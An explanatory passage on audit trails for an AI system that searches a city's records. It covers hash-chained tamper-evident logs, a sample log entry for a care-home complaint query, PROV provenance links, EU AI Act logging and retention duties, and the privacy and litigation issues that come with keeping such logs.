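If the administrator changes only the answer, the second entry no longer matches its stored hash of 125. If he replaces that hash with 152, the third entry no longer matches its own hash, and each further correction causes a mismatch in the next entry until the end of the log. Under the made-up rule, he could also hide the change by adjusting another number in the same entry. The real design uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with it.

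However, an administrator who controls the whole file can recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards, or delete the last few entries, and the log will still pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain and checking any signatures confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but a plain chain can't establish this unless somebody outside the administrator's control holds a recent hash. If the city's external auditor had noted the hash 105 on 4 March, a log ending in 294 would expose the forgery. The paper lists external timestamping as one way to strengthen the log, but it is close to essential for evidence that may end up in court.

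The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that had left some file access through Microsoft 365 Copilot unlogged. An institution can look for such gaps by asking the model test questions whose source files are known and checking that every one of those files appears in the log.

### A working library without a field test

Ojewale and colleagues built part of their design as an open-source Python library. It can record requests to a web server and training runs that use a popular Hugging Face toolkit. A separate command lets managers enter approvals without changing the application's code. The library writes everything to one text file, and a checking function reports how many entries it examined and where the first mismatch occurred.

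The paper offers a sensible specification and evidence that it can be built. It describes the extra work as modest but reports no measurements of speed, storage or staff time, and no auditor tried the system. Both case studies are invented. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators use the log to establish which version was running, with what settings and on whose authority. The bank would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. The paper calls for research on how auditors use such logs and whether the logs change anyone's behaviour.

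For the city, the library's main gap is how little it records about ordinary questions. By default, it stores hashes of the request and response, the time taken and perhaps a short preview. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of an answer is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a lost answer from it. The design allows for a fuller log elsewhere, with tighter access, and that log would have to contain most of what a reviewer needs.

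### The entry for a single answer

For the care-home question, a full entry might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Staff number 4471, licensing team, 3 March 2026, 10:42 | Who asked, and was it before the appeal decision of 12 May? |
| Prompt | "How many complaints about care home 112 did the city uphold in 2025?" | Was the question neutral or leading? |
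| Hidden instructions | Version 6: use only the supplied passages | Did the city's own instructions affect the answer? |
| Model and settings | Supplier's model, January version; temperature 0 | Could a new model explain a different answer in September? |
| Search | Index 14; rewritten as "upheld complaints home 112 2025"; limit of 10 | Could this search have found every relevant complaint? |
| Access filter | Excludes sealed safeguarding files | Did her permissions hide any records? |
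| Passages | Ten chunks, from complaint 0418 (version 1, score 0.83) to complaint 0977 (version 1, score 0.79); best chunk left out scored 0.79 | What text did the model receive? |
| Output | "The city upheld ten complaints", with ten links | What exactly did she read? |
| Human review | 4 March: opened three links, ran no database query | Did anyone check the answer? |
| Later use | 4 March: copied into report 226, sent to two managers | Who needs the correction? |

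The hidden instructions are text that the operator places before every question and that users normally never see. Recording their version number is enough if the city keeps every version. The access filter is easy to forget, but it should be recorded too, because wider permissions alone could give a colleague a different answer to the same question on the same day.

Few logs would include the score of the best chunk that the search left out, though it is very easy to save. Here the tenth and eleventh chunks scored the same, so the limit of ten excluded a match as good as one it included. That should make a reviewer suspect that the answer is incomplete. A large drop in score after the tenth chunk would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that nothing was missing. If the system searches several times before answering, the log needs the search fields for each search.

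The last two rows describe events from the following day. Since nobody may edit an entry in a chained log, the system has to record them as new entries that carry the identifier of the original answer.

Human review is the hardest field to fill in well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor oversight or uncorrected mistakes. Software can record that an official opened three links, but not whether she read them. A box marked "I have checked this answer" would record even less, because staff would soon tick it by habit. Asking her to name the record or query she checked the answer against would take a few seconds longer and give a reviewer something to test.

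### Describing the links in PROV

A reviewer has to follow these fields from one system to another, for example from the chatbot to the filing system that holds report 226. PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gives different programs a common way to describe the links. It calls a thing such as a chunk or a report an *entity*, a process such as a search an *activity*, and a responsible person, organisation or program an *agent*. In a shortened form of its notation, the care-home answer looks like this:

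```text
used(search, index-14)
wasGeneratedBy(ten-chunks, search)
used(writing, ten-chunks)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, writing)
wasAssociatedWith(writing, official-4471)
wasDerivedFrom(report-226, answer)
```

The search used index 14 and produced ten chunks. The official was responsible for starting the writing step, which used those chunks and produced the answer. The figure in her report came from that answer.

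PROV separates *used* from *wasDerivedFrom*, which suits language models well. The city knows that the writing step received all ten chunks, so it can record that the step used them. It doesn't know which chunks affected the answer, and under PROV, an activity can use an input and produce an output without the output being derived from that input. A system that automatically recorded the answer as derived from every chunk it cited would record derivations the city can't confirm.

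A record of which chunks each writing step used is enough for corrections. When the appeal panel overturns a complaint, the city can look up each writing step that used one of the complaint's chunks, then the answer from that step, then any report that quotes the answer. Some of those answers may not have depended on the complaint, but notifying their users unnecessarily takes only one email each, while missing a report leaves the error in place.

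Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, uses PROV in a design for official decisions that staff prepare with AI. Everything the model writes must link to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved material and any human edits. The software rejects a claim unless it links to at least one piece of permitted evidence or is labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. This would keep claims with no source, such as some of those in the withdrawn court orders, from entering the file unnoticed, but it would still accept the count of "ten", which has ten genuine complaints attached as evidence. Moghaddam also lets an institution list the steps that each type of claim requires, so the city could require a database query for every count. Moghaddam argues from the rules and worked examples, not from a trial.

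### What a complete log leaves open

Even a complete log doesn't show which passages influenced the answer. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as running the question again without one of the passages. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their design, which can establish the order of events but not that one caused another.

The log also can't list the relevant records that the search didn't fetch, which in this case are the other 27 complaints. The limit of ten and the equal scores only suggest that some records were missed, so the city still needs a dated copy of the collection to identify them.

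The log also doesn't cover tools the institution doesn't run. West Midlands Police could have kept perfect records of its approved software and still had no entry for an unauthorised Copilot search. If the official reads "ten" on her screen and repeats it in a phone call, the field that records how the answer was later used will also be empty.

An approval shows that a manager agreed to something, but not that the manager was right. Even if an attestation that the index is complete is false, it identifies the person who can be asked about it.

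### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system checked, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Most of these have an obvious counterpart in the care-home entry, but the article has no such list for systems that search records, so a supplier could argue that a much less detailed log is enough.

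Technical standards may eventually settle what an audit trail has to record. But according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a supplier hosts everything, the city may control few logs and will depend on its contract to see the rest.

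Six months is a short time to keep logs of a public decision. The English prosecutor's invented citation came to light only about two weeks before a six-month log would have expired, though the Act does not apply to that case. The Mississippi appeal took more than a year. A sensible institution would base the retention period on how long people have to challenge the decision.

Many record-search systems fall outside these duties. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that matter most to public bodies. The table applies that list to some examples. These classifications are interpretations, and small differences in purpose could change them.

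| System | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Answers officials' questions about complaints against a care-home company | Probably not high-risk, because the list doesn't cover it |
| Reads an applicant's records and assesses her eligibility for an essential public benefit | High-risk |
| Helps judges research the facts and law of a case, and sold for that purpose | High-risk, unless an exemption applies |
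| Only indexes and searches files before a caseworker assesses a benefit claim | Possibly exempt as a preparatory task, but not if it profiles people |

The exemption for preparatory tasks matters most here because the Act's introductory text lists indexing and searching files as examples. But a system that retrieves a claimant's file and then writes "she does not meet the residence condition" does more than search. Under the 2026 amendments, a provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

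Those amendments also postponed the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A city that installs an eligibility system in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years without the logs the Act requires. Waiting would be unwise, because people will challenge decisions made in those years too.

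### Storage and staff privacy

If 2,000 city employees each ask ten questions a day, the passages take up about 150 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The city could avoid most of that storage by logging only each passage's identifier and version, provided it keeps every old version that a log entry refers to. Searching the log is a bigger problem. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of entries, which nobody can review without software that filters them and flags anomalies.

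The log also records how employees work. A manager could use it to see who asks basic questions, who uses the system late at night or who seems to be slow. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. The AI Act offers limited help, since it requires employers to inform employees before they become subject to a system at work only if that system is high-risk.

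If staff think that their managers read every question, some will use a chatbot on their own phones, and the city will have no record of those conversations. The city could reduce the temptation by allowing access to the log only for a named investigation, with a second person's agreement, and by recording each time someone reads it. Staff should know these rules before they start using the system.

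### Personal data in an unalterable log

Prompts and passages about care homes will contain residents' names and details of their health. Because the log copies text from many files, someone who can read all of it may see records that the ordinary access rules would keep from them. The log therefore needs protection at least as strict as that of the most sensitive file it draws on.

Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping personal content to a minimum and preferring descriptive data to raw text. That protects residents but removes some of the most useful evidence. Without the prompt, a reviewer can't tell whether an officer asked a neutral question about visiting football fans or a leading one. Keeping the text for a limited time under strict controls is probably better than never recording it.

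A chained log makes deletion awkward, because removing a name from an old entry breaks the chain. The city can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate store and only its hash in the chain. Staff can then delete the text when the retention period ends, or earlier if data protection law requires it, without breaking the chain. The software should add a long random number to each text before computing the hash and delete the number along with the text. Otherwise somebody could guess a short answer such as "ten", compute its hash and see whether it matches.

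### Logs in lawsuits

Logs that an institution keeps for its own reviews can become evidence for its opponents. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how the model reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so the order made it keep chats that users with no connection to the lawsuit had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

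OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The publishers had a legitimate need for evidence, but someone who deleted a conversation in April could not have foreseen this use of it.

The order shows that a court can override a supplier's promise to delete data. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or API customers whose agreements required OpenAI to retain no data. A city could seek similar terms and keep the audit trail on its own servers. A court could still order the city to produce its log, but probably in a dispute about the city's own decisions, where the city would be a party and could argue for limits.

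Deleting old log entries on a published schedule, with a procedure for suspending deletion when a dispute begins, is much easier to defend than keeping no log. Some lawyers may advise keeping none, because a log could show that an official relied on a wrong answer without checking it. The care-home owner's lawyers would certainly want the entry of 3 March. But without the log, the city would lose the evidence that its official had asked a fair question and that the system had returned only ten complaints. It would also have no list of the people who still needed the correction. Once the city expects a lawsuit, deleting the log may itself be unlawful.
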